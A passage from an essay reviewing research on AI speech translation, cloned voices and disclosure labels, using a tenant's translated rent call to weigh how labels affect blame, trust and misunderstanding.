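That may well happen, but the landlord doesn't need to think about the machine during every sentence, as long as the signal is there when something sounds wrong. If the tenant, who has always been polite, suddenly says "I won't pay", the landlord can look at the caption and remember that software chose the word "won't". The landlord can't look back at a notice spoken twenty minutes earlier. A generic voice is even harder to ignore than a caption, because the landlord has to listen to it to find out what the tenant said, but the landlord may still stop thinking of it as a machine's.

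The objection is stronger when nothing sounds wrong. A landlord who hears "I apologise for the inconvenience and will pay on the tenth" has no reason to look at the caption, and a louder or more frequent signal wouldn't provide one. To point out a doubtful sentence, the system would have to interrupt, as interpreters do with "interpreter correction". People are more likely to notice an interruption if the system hasn't been beeping throughout the call, so the constant signal should be quiet and the system should interrupt only for doubtful words.

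### Telling people apart

The other common objection is that a generic voice makes it hard to tell the tenant from the tenant's brother. Giving each speaker a different stock voice solves this for two people, though the listeners Ma and colleagues tested still preferred clones. In a meeting of eight, it would be hard to remember which stock voice belongs to whom.

Anyone who can see a screen can tell who is speaking from the names in the captions. On the phone, the original speech can identify the speaker, because the landlord hears the brother's real voice start in Portuguese before the generic voice takes over in English. Another option is to clone each speaker's voice and add a light version of the robotic effect. This might keep enough of the pitch and rhythm for the landlord to recognise the brother, while making it plain that he isn't the one speaking English. Designers would have to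 test how light the effect could be before listeners stopped noticing it, preferably on people who know the speakers, since a clone is most likely to fool them.

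## What listeners misjudge when they do not know a machine is involved

The case for a lasting signal assumes that a landlord who doesn't notice the machine will misjudge something about the tenant. Opponents of signalling can reply that a good translation leaves the landlord little to misjudge except which languages the tenant speaks. Experiments can partly settle this, but the most direct ones used typed chat and email, with translation software that is now old.

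### Whose clumsy English is it?

When a foreign partner's English is clumsy, the partner may write English poorly, or may write well in another language and have a bad translator. In 2014 Ge Gao and colleagues tested whether people's opinion of the partner depends on which explanation they choose. The team had native English speakers who knew no other language work with bilingual native Chinese speakers on a map navigation task over text chat, as Lim, Cosley and Fussell (2022) recount in *Understanding Cross-lingual Pragmatic Misunderstandings in Email Communication*.

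Software translated some of the Chinese speakers' messages, while others were written in English. The researchers also controlled what participants believed by telling them that machine translation was or wasn't in use. People who thought it was in use blamed their partner less for misunderstandings and rated the partner more favourably. Gao's team suspected that these participants were blaming the software instead.

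Because the researchers controlled what people believed about the machine, this is good evidence that the belief affects how they judge the person. It doesn't show that the belief makes their judgements more accurate. Someone who wrongly believes a machine translated a message might excuse a partner whose own writing was confusing.

### Politeness lost in translation

Lim, Cosley and Fussell tested whether readers can tell what attitude a writer meant to convey. People can understand a request and still misread its tone. One of their examples is a friendly Chinese invitation that translates literally as "Come and eat with us, or I will get mad at you!" An English reader will realise this is about dinner but may find it rude.

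Native English and native Chinese speakers, recruited through a large US university, wrote emails making requests, such as asking a boss for a week off or an apartment office to cancel a mistaken fine. The Chinese speakers wrote some emails in English and some in Chinese, which Microsoft's Bing translated into English. Every writer rated how polite, friendly or strong they had meant to sound. Then 225 Americans who spoke only English each read six of the emails and rated them on the same scales.

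| Average result | Native speaker's English | Chinese speaker's English | Machine-translated Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between intended and perceived politeness (points on a 1–7 scale) | 1.32 | 1.45 | 1.65 |
| Gap between intended and perceived boldness (points on a 1–7 scale) | 1.29 | 1.36 | 1.72 |
| Clarity (1–7) | 5.93 | 5.69 | 4.48 |
| Willingness to reply and grant the request (1–7) | 5.43 | 5.29 | 4.66 |
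| Grammar errors per email | 1.8 | 3.0 | 1.6 |

Readers misjudged the writer's tone more often in the translated emails than in the ones Chinese speakers had written in English, even though the translations had about half as many grammar errors. The difference in politeness was small, and it disappeared when Lim and colleagues looked only at Chinese speakers who had spent two years or less in English-speaking countries. The writers had also scored high on English tests. A tenant who knows no English can't choose to write in it, so the comparison matters most to people who can.

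The experiment also varied what readers knew. Some saw only English names and no information about the writer. Others saw Chinese names on the emails by Chinese speakers, with a note that the writer wasn't a native English speaker. A third group got the same information and also learned which emails a machine had translated.

Readers who knew nothing about the writers or the translation thought the translated emails were about one point less polite than the writers had intended. The gap was only about a quarter of a point among readers who knew that the writer wasn't a native speaker. These readers also found the emails clearer and were more willing to grant the requests. Also knowing about the machine translation made no further difference.

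Lim's result seems to conflict with Gao's, but the two studies made different comparisons. Gao's team told some participants that there was no machine translation. Lim's team didn't tell its readers this, and Lim and colleagues suggest that those who saw a Chinese name may have guessed that software was involved. People also have more misunderstandings to assign blame for in a live chat than in a single email.

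The most useful fact for the landlord may be that the tenant is speaking Portuguese. An unmarked voice clone speaking fluent English hides this, but a label such as "Translated from Portuguese" would show it. Revealing it can also hurt the tenant. Lim and colleagues cite field experiments in which people with foreign-sounding names got fewer replies from employers and people looking for a roommate.

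### When the errors stop showing

Both experiments predate current translation software, which rarely produces the broken English that made people wonder whose fault it was. That should help the tenant, who is less likely to seem careless or badly educated to the landlord. But if a mistranslation is fluent, the landlord has no reason to suspect the software.

*Understanding and Being Understood* (Robertson and Díaz, 2022) shows how this happens in 19 typed role plays conducted through Google Translate in 2021. Each pair discussed building repairs as tenant and landlord, a cleaning job or a nanny's job. One person wrote in English and the other in Spanish, Farsi, Igbo or Tagalog. Everybody knew that a machine was translating.

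One participant, playing a tenant, asked in Igbo when the landlord could get someone to fix the ceiling. The translation the landlord read was "Please hurry up and get someone to fix the ceiling". He had correctly blamed the translator for untranslated or nonsensical words in earlier messages, but this message made sense, so he thought the tenant was being impatient. He later told the researchers that he hadn't expected the impatience.

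In another role play, a parent said a child had a cashew allergy and asked whether the nanny had experience with allergies. The nanny, reading in Igbo, thought the parent was saying the child was stubborn and replied "I can handle them". The parent took that as reassurance about the allergy. Until he saw the transcript, the nanny told the researchers he had understood everything.

Knowing about the machine didn't help any of these people at the moment of the mistake. Robertson and Díaz worry that people forget about machine translation as it gets more fluent, and they suggest making it more visible, partly because of Gao's result. A reminder would have helped the landlord once he felt surprised, but it would have done little for the parent, who wasn't surprised.

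People also miss errors when they can see the original. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, tested 452 visitors to a language museum in Washington, DC. Participants read Spanish messages from a fictional visitor who had lost something in the museum, each with an English translation, and chose which of two pictures matched the place she described. Some translations were faulty. One turned "I stepped on letters and signs of many languages" into "Write letters and signs of many languages", which pointed to a wall of handwritten notes instead of the decorated floor.

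Visitors who knew Spanish well spotted the errors. Those who knew some Spanish noticed clumsy English but not wrong meanings. The 63 visitors who knew no Spanish noticed neither problem, even though other English speakers had found the clumsy sentences odd in an earlier test. Wrong meanings led people without good Spanish to choose the wrong picture more often, but didn't significantly lower their confidence. Xiao and colleagues concluded that such users often rely on a translation because they don't know how to check it, rather than because they are sure it is right.

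The task was a game with nothing at stake. A landlord who is owed rent would probably read more carefully, but careful reading can't reveal that "I won't pay" should have been "I can't pay". *Translation in the Hands of Many* describes the same danger of believable but wrong translations, and adds that users who get a warning also need to know what to do next.

Because translation is now fluent, telling listeners about the machine may help less than it did in 2014, at least until someone discovers a mistake. In Gao's chats, people could use the signal to explain misunderstandings they had already noticed. On the tenant's call, the signal has to make the landlord doubt a sentence that sounds normal, which is harder.

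### How often translated requests still fail

Hidden errors matter because they are not rare in current systems. *OUVIA* (Attanasio, Savoldi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether translated speech serves its purpose, using requests translated from English into Portuguese. The 174 speakers were white Americans, Black Americans and native Hindi speakers. They read out requests of 40 to 60 words, such as a description of symptoms or a taxi booking, and one of four systems translated each recording.

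A Portuguese speaker then read the translation and answered questions about its content, and a bilingual checker marked the answers. The original speakers rated how satisfied they were with the translation, how much they trusted it and whether they would use it in real life, both before and after seeing how the Portuguese speaker had done.

Only about half of the 1,738 translations had an average rating of at least 4 out of 5. The proportion was about 66% for white Americans, 49% for Black Americans and 43% for Hindi speakers. Checkers also gave the Hindi speakers' translations lower marks for quality. Whether the Portuguese speaker got the details right predicted the ratings better than an overall quality score did. This fits the tenant's problem, because an otherwise excellent translation can still get a word as important as "won't" wrong.

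Ratings fell in all three groups after speakers saw the results, and they fell twice as far among Hindi speakers as among white Americans. The speakers couldn't read Portuguese, so they had first judged the translation with no way to check it. A tenant on an unmarked call can't check the translation either, and may hang up believing the landlord understood.

Attanasio and colleagues tested systems whose developers have released the underlying models, and the products in Meet, Teams or DeepL may well do better. But participants read prepared text aloud in quiet rooms, which is easier for a system to translate than an anxious call about rent. People also read the translation instead of hearing it, so the study can't show how a cloned or generic voice would have affected their understanding.

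### Who gets the blame

When a conversation goes badly, the people in it look for somebody to blame. The researcher Madeleine Elish called a person who takes the blame for an automated system's failure a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the passengers. In her examples, people blamed pilots and plant operators for failures that the machinery did much to cause. Similarly, if a machine mistranslates a tenant's words as "I won't pay", a landlord who doesn't know a machine is involved may blame the tenant.

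Hohenstein and Jung (2020), in *AI as a moral crumple zone*, found that people can also blame the AI for what a person does. Their student participants each chatted with a partner who was secretly working for the researchers. The pair had ten minutes to agree which five of nine people should get a place in a lifeboat. The partner cooperated in half of the chats and followed a script that made agreement impossible in the rest. Some pairs used WhatsApp, and others used Google Allo, a now-discontinued messaging app in which AI suggested ready-made replies.

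After a failed chat on WhatsApp, participants assigned their partner 83.5% of the responsibility on average. On Allo, which offered AI-suggested replies, they assigned the partner 64%. They took about the same share themselves in both apps and assigned the difference to the AI, even though the partner never used a suggested reply. When the chat succeeded, they gave the AI almost no credit.

Part of this shift may come from the questionnaire. Only Allo users could choose "AI" as an answer, and people who can divide blame three ways will probably give each party less. But Allo users also trusted an uncooperative partner more (3.0 against 1.9 on the study's scale), and the questions about trust in the partner didn't have this flaw. The two apps also differ in other ways. People wrote more informally on Allo, and this friendlier style might explain some of the extra trust.

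Hohenstein and Jung studied suggested replies, where a person decides whether to send the AI's words. Translation software changes every sentence, so it would be a more plausible cause of a problem, and listeners could easily shift more blame from the speaker to the software. That would be fair to a tenant whose "can't" was translated as "won't", but it would also help a tenant who did refuse and says the next day that the software got it wrong.

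### Hearing that a voice is synthetic

Listeners need notice that a machine is speaking because they cannot reliably hear it for themselves. Estimates of their accuracy vary widely. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) reviews earlier experiments, many of which found that people judge correctly 60% to 80% of the time, while a few found accuracy far below chance. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), participants listened to scam calls, some with human voices and some with AI voices, and identified 37.5% correctly, fewer than they would be expected to get by guessing at random.

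Experiments differ in the type of speech, the software and the listeners, so no single percentage applies to the landlord. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes a more useful comparison, from a 2025 experiment by Barrington and colleagues. Participants judged a clone and the real speaker to be the same person about 80% of the time, but were right about whether a voice was AI-generated only about 60% of the time. A clone can therefore convince people of who is speaking even when they are unsure whether the voice is AI-generated.

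Listeners may also sense that something is wrong without identifying it. Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026), in *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, had 47 Americans listen to 20 recordings and mark any parts that sounded artificial. Some recordings were genuine, some were entirely synthetic, and some were genuine with synthetic pieces spliced in. Participants marked only 8.3% of the entirely synthetic speech.

The participants were less gullible than that figure suggests. When Erscoi and Kinnunen pooled the marks, the group judged all five entirely synthetic recordings to be partly synthetic rather than genuine. Participants also rated those recordings worst for qualities such as expressiveness and clarity. On a phone call, a similar vague unease could make the landlord think the tenant sounds cold or evasive, when the software is the cause.

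People in these experiments knew to look for fakes. The landlord is thinking about the rent and will probably do worse. Knowing the tenant helps far more than having a good ear, because a landlord who knows that the tenant speaks no English needs no acoustic clue. Someone who correctly identifies a voice as synthetic still doesn't know that it is translating, since it could equally belong to a speech aid or a scammer.

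### What the landlord concludes from "I won't pay"

Suppose the faulty system turns the tenant's sentence into "I won't pay before the tenth" and speaks it in a clone of the tenant's voice.

A landlord who doesn't know about the machine will conclude that the tenant has the money and is refusing to pay. The bluntness will seem deliberate too, since a fluent English speaker could have said "I'm afraid" or "I'm sorry". Lim's readers made a milder version of this mistake when they didn't know the writer was a foreigner. If the tenant later insists "I never refused", the landlord will remember hearing the refusal in the tenant's own voice and may decide that the tenant is lying.

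A landlord who knows a machine is involved may still believe at first that the tenant is refusing to pay. The sentence is fluent and tenants do sometimes refuse, so it is no more suspicious than "Please hurry up" was. Asking "Do you mean you can't?" would solve the problem, but the landlord isn't confused, and even confused people often don't ask. Robertson and Díaz counted 60 messages in which participants ignored a part that confused them and only 20 in which they asked for clarification.

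The landlord may judge the tenant's character a little less harshly, though the evidence for this is weak. In *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues, 2025), participants read a message from a fictional friend who either apologised for a badly received event or blamed the reader for it. Some copies carried the label "parts of this message were written with the help of AI". Participants rated how likely a warm person and a cold person would each be to write such a message. The researchers used these ratings to calculate a score between 0 and 1, where 0.5 means the message gives no clue about the writer's warmth.

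The message of blame scored 0.39 without the label, which suggests a slightly cold writer, and 0.50 with it, but the difference was not statistically significant. In a second experiment, participants also gave the friend similar warmth ratings whether or not the blame was labelled. The label referred to help with writing. People aren't responsible for a translator's choice of words in quite the same way, so a translation label might soften the landlord's judgement more, but Khadpe and colleagues didn't test one.

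Knowing that a machine is involved helps most clearly later, when the tenant objects. Both people can then attribute the problem to a software mistake, and the landlord doesn't have to believe that the tenant has changed their story.

With the polishing system, the landlord has a reason to be pleased instead. The unlabelled apology in Khadpe's experiment scored 0.75, so readers saw it as a sign of warmth, and the label reduced that to 0.50. The landlord will likewise think well of the tenant for an apology the tenant never made. A label would remove some of that undeserved credit. (It would also take credit from a tenant who really had apologised, which is part of the disclosure penalty.)

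### The experiment that is missing

None of these studies varied both the voice listeners heard and what they knew about it during a live spoken translation. Gao's team and Lim's varied what people knew, but used text. In their test of cloned voices, Ma and colleagues varied the voice but not the disclosure. Erscoi and Kinnunen did label some recordings, but as coming from a verified source, and the label had no reliable effect on how well people spotted synthetic speech. *VIPBench* (2026) collected almost 125,000 judgements from 1,290 listeners, who compared pairs of recordings rather than talking to anyone.

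One feasible experiment would have people playing landlords negotiate by phone with tenants who speak another language, through a translation system that speaks in either a clone of the tenant's voice or a plainly generic one. Half of the landlords in each group would get a notice that a machine was involved. The researchers would plant a few fluent mistakes, including "can't" translated as "won't", and record whether anyone asked about them. Afterwards they would ask the landlords what the tenant had said and what sort of person the tenant seemed to be, then reveal the mistakes and ask again.

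If landlords who heard a labelled clone did as well as those who heard a generic voice, there would be little reason to stop speakers from using clones of their own voices. If the landlords who heard the clone asked fewer questions, or still held the refusal against the tenant after learning that it was a mistake, the label would not be enough. The calls would have to be long enough for landlords to forget a notice, and some landlords should already know their tenant's voice.

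## What disclosure does to trust in the speaker

Telling a landlord that a machine is translating for a tenant may spare the tenant some of the blame for its mistakes, but it may also make the landlord trust the tenant less. The tenant can't hold the conversation without the software, so if labels were compulsory, any loss of trust would fall on the person who most needed help. Researchers have measured this loss of trust many times for AI that helps people write, but much less often for AI that translates.

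### Thirteen experiments and a dismissal letter

Khadpe and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment in which Jakesch and colleagues found that people trusted Airbnb hosts less if they knew that AI had written the hosts' profiles. This happened when people saw a mixture of AI-written and human-written profiles, and they distrusted the hosts whose profiles they believed AI had written. People who saw only AI-written profiles trusted the hosts as much as they would have trusted hosts with human-written profiles. According to Zhu and Molnar's *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025), Hohenstein and colleagues found a similar effect in messaging in 2023. People judged their partner more negatively when they thought the partner was using suggested replies.

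Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona then tested disclosure across many kinds of work in "The transparency dilemma" (2025). Trust fell in all 13 of their experiments, which had more than 5,000 participants in total. Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor used AI for grading, investors trusted firms 18% less when the firms' advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers who disclosed it 20% less (Ober, 2025, *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*).

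In the grading experiment, students had less trust in the teacher who disclosed using AI than in one who disclosed help from a human assistant or one who mentioned no help (Glessmer, 2025, *Currently readin Schilke & Reimann*). In the experiments, published in OBHDP (2025), trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory. A landlord may therefore trust the tenant less even if the software labels every call and the tenant has no say in it.

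In *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, Schilke and Reimann (2026) report a follow-up experiment to find the reason. They asked 94 people to imagine working in a warehouse and showed them a letter dismissing a co-worker. Half also saw that the managing director had drafted it with ChatGPT, and the rest saw a loading symbol instead. Trust in the director averaged 2.38 with the disclosure and 2.81 without it, a standardised difference (d) of 0.46, or a little under half the typical spread of people's ratings. Researchers conventionally call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

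Participants who knew about ChatGPT found the director's way of working less typical. The statistical model suggests that this made him seem less committed and less authentic, and so less trustworthy. The ratings all came from a single questionnaire, so the order of these steps is less certain than the drop in trust. If the model is right, the penalty should shrink as AI use becomes normal. It isn't clear that this has happened yet, since Reimann told Ober that even people who used AI often trusted the discloser less.

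### What the speaker loses

An AI label doesn't always make people think less of the sender. In their second experiment, Khadpe and colleagues added messages of thanks and bragging to the apologies and blame from John, a fictional friend. They asked 280 people to rate how warm John seemed on a seven-point scale, with or without the AI label.

| John's message | Warmth without label | Warmth with label |
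|---|---|---|
| Thanks | 5.59 | 4.76 |
| Apology | 5.83 | 4.75 |
| Brag | 4.08 | 4.31 |
| Blame | 4.08 | 4.22 |

Only the drops for thanks and apologies were statistically significant. Khadpe and colleagues conclude that the label makes a message weaker evidence about its sender, whether that evidence is favourable or unfavourable. This changes how to interpret the earlier studies, which mostly used friendly messages such as greetings and so could only find a loss.

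The label also made John seem less competent (4.09 with it, 4.70 without), which their theory doesn't cover. The drop didn't differ significantly between the kinds of message. The tenant's "I can't pay before the tenth" has little warmth to lose, so on this evidence the bigger risk of labelling it is that the landlord will think the tenant less capable.

Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, measured how disclosure changed each reader's view of a text's supposed author. They had 261 people in Japan read texts and rate the supposed authors. They then told the readers what percentage of each text AI had generated or edited, highlighted those sentences, and asked them to rate the authors again. The percentages were invented, because AI had written all the texts.

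Across 990 pairs of ratings, the higher the percentage, the more readers marked down the author's trustworthiness, caring, competence and likability. Ratings fell most for personal letters, such as a thank-you letter or a note to a friend in hospital. On seven-point scales, they fell about a third of a point more on each trust question and half a point more on each question about caring than they did for factual texts such as an encyclopedia entry, but competence ratings fell less for letters than for factual texts.

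Readers who knew more about AI tended to be more forgiving. But all the readers answered the same questions immediately before and after the disclosure, so some may have guessed that the researchers expected a change. Their situation also differs from that of a landlord who sees the label from the start and has no earlier opinion of the tenant to revise.

*AI Does Not Alter Perceptions of Text Messages* (2024) tested whether believing that AI had helped write a message changed how people perceived its tone and clarity. Readers can find a message clear and friendly and still think less of the sender, so the paper doesn't contradict the evidence above, despite its title.

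### Getting found out

People can avoid the penalty by not disclosing that they used AI, as long as nobody finds out. Zhu and Molnar asked 647 Americans to imagine an email from someone called Alex, such as a thank-you note from a friend or an application from a nanny. They told one group that Alex had written the whole email, and a second that AI had generated it and Alex had changed nothing. They told a third group that either was possible, and told a fourth nothing about AI.

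Participants rated Alex on ten traits, including sincerity and intelligence. On a combined scale with an average of about zero, Alex scored 0.39 as the sole writer and −0.94 when AI had written everything. This difference (d = 1.69) is more than three times as large as the one in the warehouse experiment, probably in part because Alex contributed about as little as a sender can when AI wrote everything. A tenant who composes a sentence in Portuguese and has software translate it contributes much more to the message.

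People who heard nothing about AI rated Alex at 0.43, almost the same as people who knew that Alex had written the email. Yet 46% of participants had used AI to write or edit a message in the previous two weeks. Even those who knew that AI might have written the email rated Alex at 0.13, about a fifth of the way from the human score to the AI score. If they were averaging the two cases, they put the chance that AI had written it at roughly one in five.

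Not disclosing AI use is riskier if someone else might reveal it. In Schilke and Reimann's experiments, trust fell furthest when a third party exposed the AI use, for instance after running an AI detector. In the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025), they conclude that being upfront may be the better policy.

A speaker can expect to lose less trust by hiding the machine's involvement if the chance of exposure, multiplied by the trust lost through exposure, is smaller than the trust lost through disclosure. If, for example, exposure loses one and a half times as much trust as disclosure, hiding is better only when the chance of being found out is below two in three.

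Someone who books a taxi in a foreign city through a translated call will probably never be found out, but the tenant almost certainly will be, because the landlord will eventually visit and discover that the tenant speaks no English. Having heard fluent English in the tenant's own voice, the landlord may wonder who was on the phone and what else wasn't true. The tenant may never have decided to hide anything, since the software chose how to present the translation, but the landlord has no reason to know that. None of these experiments tested this kind of discovery, and a landlord might simply be impressed by the software.

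### When the speaker had no alternative

The tenant couldn't have made the call in English, whereas the director in the warehouse experiment could have written his own letter. This difference weakens each reason Schilke and Reimann give for the penalty. People normally use a translator when they share no language. Doing so doesn't show a lack of commitment, since nobody expects a tenant to learn English before asking for ten more days. The request is also authentically the tenant's as long as the translation is faithful.

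However, the only experiment here that compared native with non-native speakers found that the penalty applied to both. In *Effects of Using Artificial Intelligence on Interpersonal Perceptions of Job Applicants*, Weiss, Liu and colleagues (2022) showed 244 Americans an application email from a fictional candidate, Jamie, whose profile listed either English or another language as native. Half of the emails carried a note in bold orange type stating that Jamie had used AI to write or revise the message.

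With the disclosure note, participants found the job applicant, Jamie, less warm, less competent and less socially attractive, and were less willing to hire them. Jamie's native language had no significant effect on these judgments, and it didn't significantly change the effect of the note. So participants apparently didn't make allowances for a non-native speaker, who had a better reason to need help.

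A second experiment, with 87 people in each group, compared help from AI with help from a friend. It used five-point scales.

| Average rating of Jamie | No help | Friend helped | AI helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | 3.47 | 3.32 | 3.09 |
| Competence | 3.67 | 3.15 | 3.34 |
| Social attractiveness | 3.19 | 2.96 | 2.64 |
| Willingness to hire | 3.38 | 2.92 | 2.85 |

Help from a friend lowered Jamie's apparent competence and chances of getting a job about as much as help from AI did. Only help from AI made Jamie seem significantly less warm and less socially attractive than an applicant without help. Part of what people call an AI penalty may therefore be a penalty for needing any help, which the tenant would also face for bringing a bilingual friend.

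But a job application tests the applicant. An employer reads the email partly to judge how well Jamie writes, so help of any kind spoils the test, whereas a landlord who wants to know when the rent will arrive isn't judging the tenant's English. Jamie's profile also listed English as a language in every version, so even the non-native Jamie could presumably have written something without help.

Most of these researchers compared disclosed AI help with a message that appeared to be the sender's own work. The tenant can't honestly send the landlord such a message. The tenant could instead use an interpreter, ask a relative who speaks English, try a few words of broken English, or say nothing until the tenth, so the labelled message would have to be compared with those options.

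### When the label is about translation

Glikson and Asscher (2023) came closest to testing the tenant's situation in *AI-mediated apology in a multilingual work context*. In three studies, they described a conflict between colleagues in which one apologised with the help of AI tools. Participants found such apologies less authentic and were less willing to forgive, and it didn't help if the apologiser volunteered that they had used AI.

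When the apologiser used only one of the three available tools, though, the apology seemed as authentic as one written without AI. Zhu and Molnar describe this limited use as translating or correcting grammar. Glikson and Asscher suggest that this use keeps the wording close to what the person originally meant.

This is the best evidence that translation alone needn't reduce trust in the speaker. It isn't conclusive, because the apologiser had also declined the other two tools, and participants may have trusted them more for that. The landlord can't see which tools the tenant declined. Translation software could make this clearer with a label such as "Translated by AI, not reworded", provided that the label is accurate.

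In *Human evaluations of machine translation in an ethically charged situation*, Asscher and Glikson (2023) also tested how people respond to a translation when they think a machine made it rather than a person. In an online experiment, they showed 284 participants a translation made for an immigrant worker who was dealing with someone more powerful. Everyone saw the same text, but some participants believed a human had translated it and others believed a machine had.

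People who thought a translation of a worker's words was made by a machine rated it less accurate and reliable. They also thought it conveyed less of the worker's culture and emotion and would help the worker less. Professional translators showed the same bias as everyone else. But these ratings all concern the translation, so they don't show whether anybody thought less of the worker.

Distrust of the translation could still hurt the worker indirectly. The lower people rated the translation, the more they wanted to change the original message. If the tenant's request goes through a letting agent who sees "translated by AI", the agent may try to improve the wording before passing it on. The landlord would then get a message that had been rephrased a second time without a label to show it.

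People who expect AI translation to be poor sometimes change their minds after reading it. Some readers interviewed for *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026) began with little faith in AI translations because they had edited poor ones or heard that they were bad. One of them said afterwards that if the book were on a shelf of human-written books, they would have "no inkling" that AI had translated it. Readers in the study still preferred human translations overall, and those who often used AI were no better at telling the two apart. A landlord with a low opinion of AI translation may likewise be reacting more to its reputation than to a tenant's translated sentence.

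Some distrust of a translation is good for the speaker. Deng, Mehandru and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond General Purpose Machine Translation*, interviewed 20 clinicians in the United States, who mostly treated machine translation as a last resort. Some used it for simple matters but called an interpreter when they needed a patient's consent. "Nobody would back me up for the Google Translate", one kidney specialist explained. Clinicians also asked patients to repeat the plan back to check what they had understood. They doubted the software rather than the patient, so the patient got a better interpreter.

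Too little distrust can be much worse. In 2017, as Deng and colleagues recount, Facebook's software translated a Palestinian man's "good morning" as "attack them", and Israeli police arrested him. A landlord who doubts the software enough to ask "Can't, or won't?" gives the tenant a chance to correct a mistranslation. Trust questionnaires need to separate this useful doubt from doubt about the tenant's honesty, though the distinction was unnecessary for most of the questionnaires described here.

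### Which words, and who reads them

In Schilke and Reimann's experiments, according to Ober, trust fell even when people disclosed that they had used AI only for proofreading, or that a human had reviewed its output. Glikson and Asscher, however, found that limited use did no harm. The tasks were different, and an apologetic colleague may get more sympathy than a professional who is paid to do the work.

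Readers in the Japanese study also seemed to care how much AI had contributed and what the text was for. Nakano and colleagues counted 183 comments in which readers approved of the AI as a suitable assistant or saw nothing wrong with it, and 125 of these were about texts with a stated AI share below half. One reader didn't mind a 10% share in a guide to industrial equipment, but another lowered their rating of an apology letter because of the same share, doubting that the apology was sincere.

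The reason given for using AI can also matter. In *Perceived Legitimacy Matters*, Li and Lu (2026) showed 1,171 people news images with different explanations. People always trusted AI-generated images less than real photographs, but they reacted better when the newsroom said it was protecting victims' privacy than when it said it was saving money or gave only a plain disclaimer.

The landlord can see why the speaker used AI if the label is "Translated from Portuguese by AI", but has to guess if it is "AI-generated". When Khadpe and colleagues asked why John had used AI, participants most often guessed that he needed help finding the right words, but some attributed it to laziness. The translation label therefore seems likely to reduce trust in the speaker less than "AI-generated" does, though none of these experiments compared the two.

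The experiments also made their disclosures very hard to miss. Weiss used bold orange type, Nakano highlighted individual sentences, and Zhu and Molnar explained what a chatbot was before saying whether Alex had used one. They therefore measured how people respond to a disclosure they have seen, not how many would notice a small caption during an argument. Outside the laboratory, HumAngle found that thousands of people commented on an invented Traoré speech, apparently unaffected by the notice in its description.

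If few landlords notice the caption, the average penalty to the speaker's reputation will be smaller on real calls than in the laboratory. But a caption that goes unnoticed also can't protect the speaker from the software's mistakes. Better wording can reduce the penalty without losing that protection.

In Jakesch's experiment, the distrust appeared when people could compare AI-written profiles with human ones. Putting the same label on every translated call might therefore help too, because the tenant would at least not look worse than other people using translation. But the landlord could still compare the tenant with callers who speak English, and Nakano and colleagues found that some readers thought better of an author after learning that AI had written none of the text.

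### A test for translation

To test whether the penalty applies to translation, researchers would need to vary how much the speaker needed it. They could give people playing landlords the same English request for ten more days, telling half that the tenant speaks no English and the other half that the tenant speaks it well but finds the software convenient. Within each half, some requests would carry the label "Translated by an interpreter", some "Translated by AI" and some "AI-generated". The landlords would rate the tenant and the translation separately, then decide whether to grant the extra time.

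If tenants who speak no English did about as well with the AI translation label as with the interpreter label, the disclosure penalty would be a weak objection to labelling translations, however badly they did with the "AI-generated" label. If they did clearly worse, speakers would have good reason to object to a compulsory label. About 75 people per group would give the study an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in the warehouse experiment, but detecting a small effect (d = 0.2) would take about 400 per group.

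One more group of landlords should hear the request in fluent English with no label. They should learn about the software only later, as a real landlord would, by meeting the tenant and finding that they can't talk to each other. If they ended up trusting the tenant less than the landlords who saw the label from the start, labelling would be in the tenant's interest, even if the label itself lowered trust.

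## When changed words stop being the speaker's own

A label such as "Translated by AI, not reworded" is only useful if somebody can say where translating ends and rewording begins. A good test is whether the tenant who said "Não consigo pagar antes do dia dez" would accept the English sentence, including its "I", as their own. Counting the changed words won't help, because even a faithful translation changes all of them.

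The tenant would have to recognise the sentence as what they said, supposing they understood the English and how a landlord would take it. They would also have to endorse it, meaning that they are willing to be held to it. The two usually go together, but a tenant who gave the wrong date by mistake would recognise an exact translation and want to take it back. A tenant who learned that the polishing system had added an apology might think "good, I should have said that", endorsing words they never spoke.

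### From a dropped pause to an invented apology

The table orders six kinds of change by how far they take the output from what the speaker said.

| Change | Example | What the tenant would have to agree to |
|---|---|---|
| Removing hesitations | "Não... não consigo pagar" becomes "I can't pay" | "The pause didn't mean anything" |
| Correcting a slip | In May, "the tenth of April" becomes "the tenth of May" | "I misspoke, and May is what I meant" |
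| Adapting an idiom | "Estou sem um tostão", which mentions an old coin, becomes "I haven't got a penny" | "That does the same job in English" |
| Softening the tone | "I'm sick of asking about the boiler" becomes "I'd be grateful for news about the boiler" | "I don't mind sounding less annoyed" |
| Summarising | Three minutes about late wages, a brother and a boiler become "I can't pay yet because my wages are late" | "You left out nothing the landlord needed to hear" |
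| Adding an apology | "I can't pay before the tenth" gains "I apologise for the inconvenience" | "I did apologise" |

The order isn't an order of danger, since a wrongly "corrected" date could cost the tenant more than a softened complaint.

The test is limited because the speaker's agreement justifies saying "I" but doesn't settle what the listener is entitled to hear. Most speakers would happily have their hesitations removed, and a tenant who paused to make up an excuse would have even more reason to want that. Court interpreters keep hesitations because a judge may need them to decide whether to believe a witness.

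When the system corrects a slip, the tenant has to agree both that they made a mistake and that the correction is right. It is safe to guess that they would agree if they promise money for April when it is already May. The guess is much less safe when a tenant who has mentioned being paid on the twelfth says they can pay on the tenth. They may have mixed up the dates or be planning to borrow the money.

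Softening is harder to judge because the speaker may want to convey annoyance. A tenant who has asked about the boiler five times wants the landlord to know that this is the last polite request. If the AI changes the message to "I'd be grateful for news", that warning is lost. The tenant would probably recognise the topic but not accept the wording as their own.

A summary in the first person suggests that the speaker decided what to leave out. If the landlord later complains that the tenant never mentioned the boiler, the tenant will correctly say that they talked about it for a full minute. It is more honest here to use reported speech, such as "The caller gave several reasons, mainly that their wages are late."

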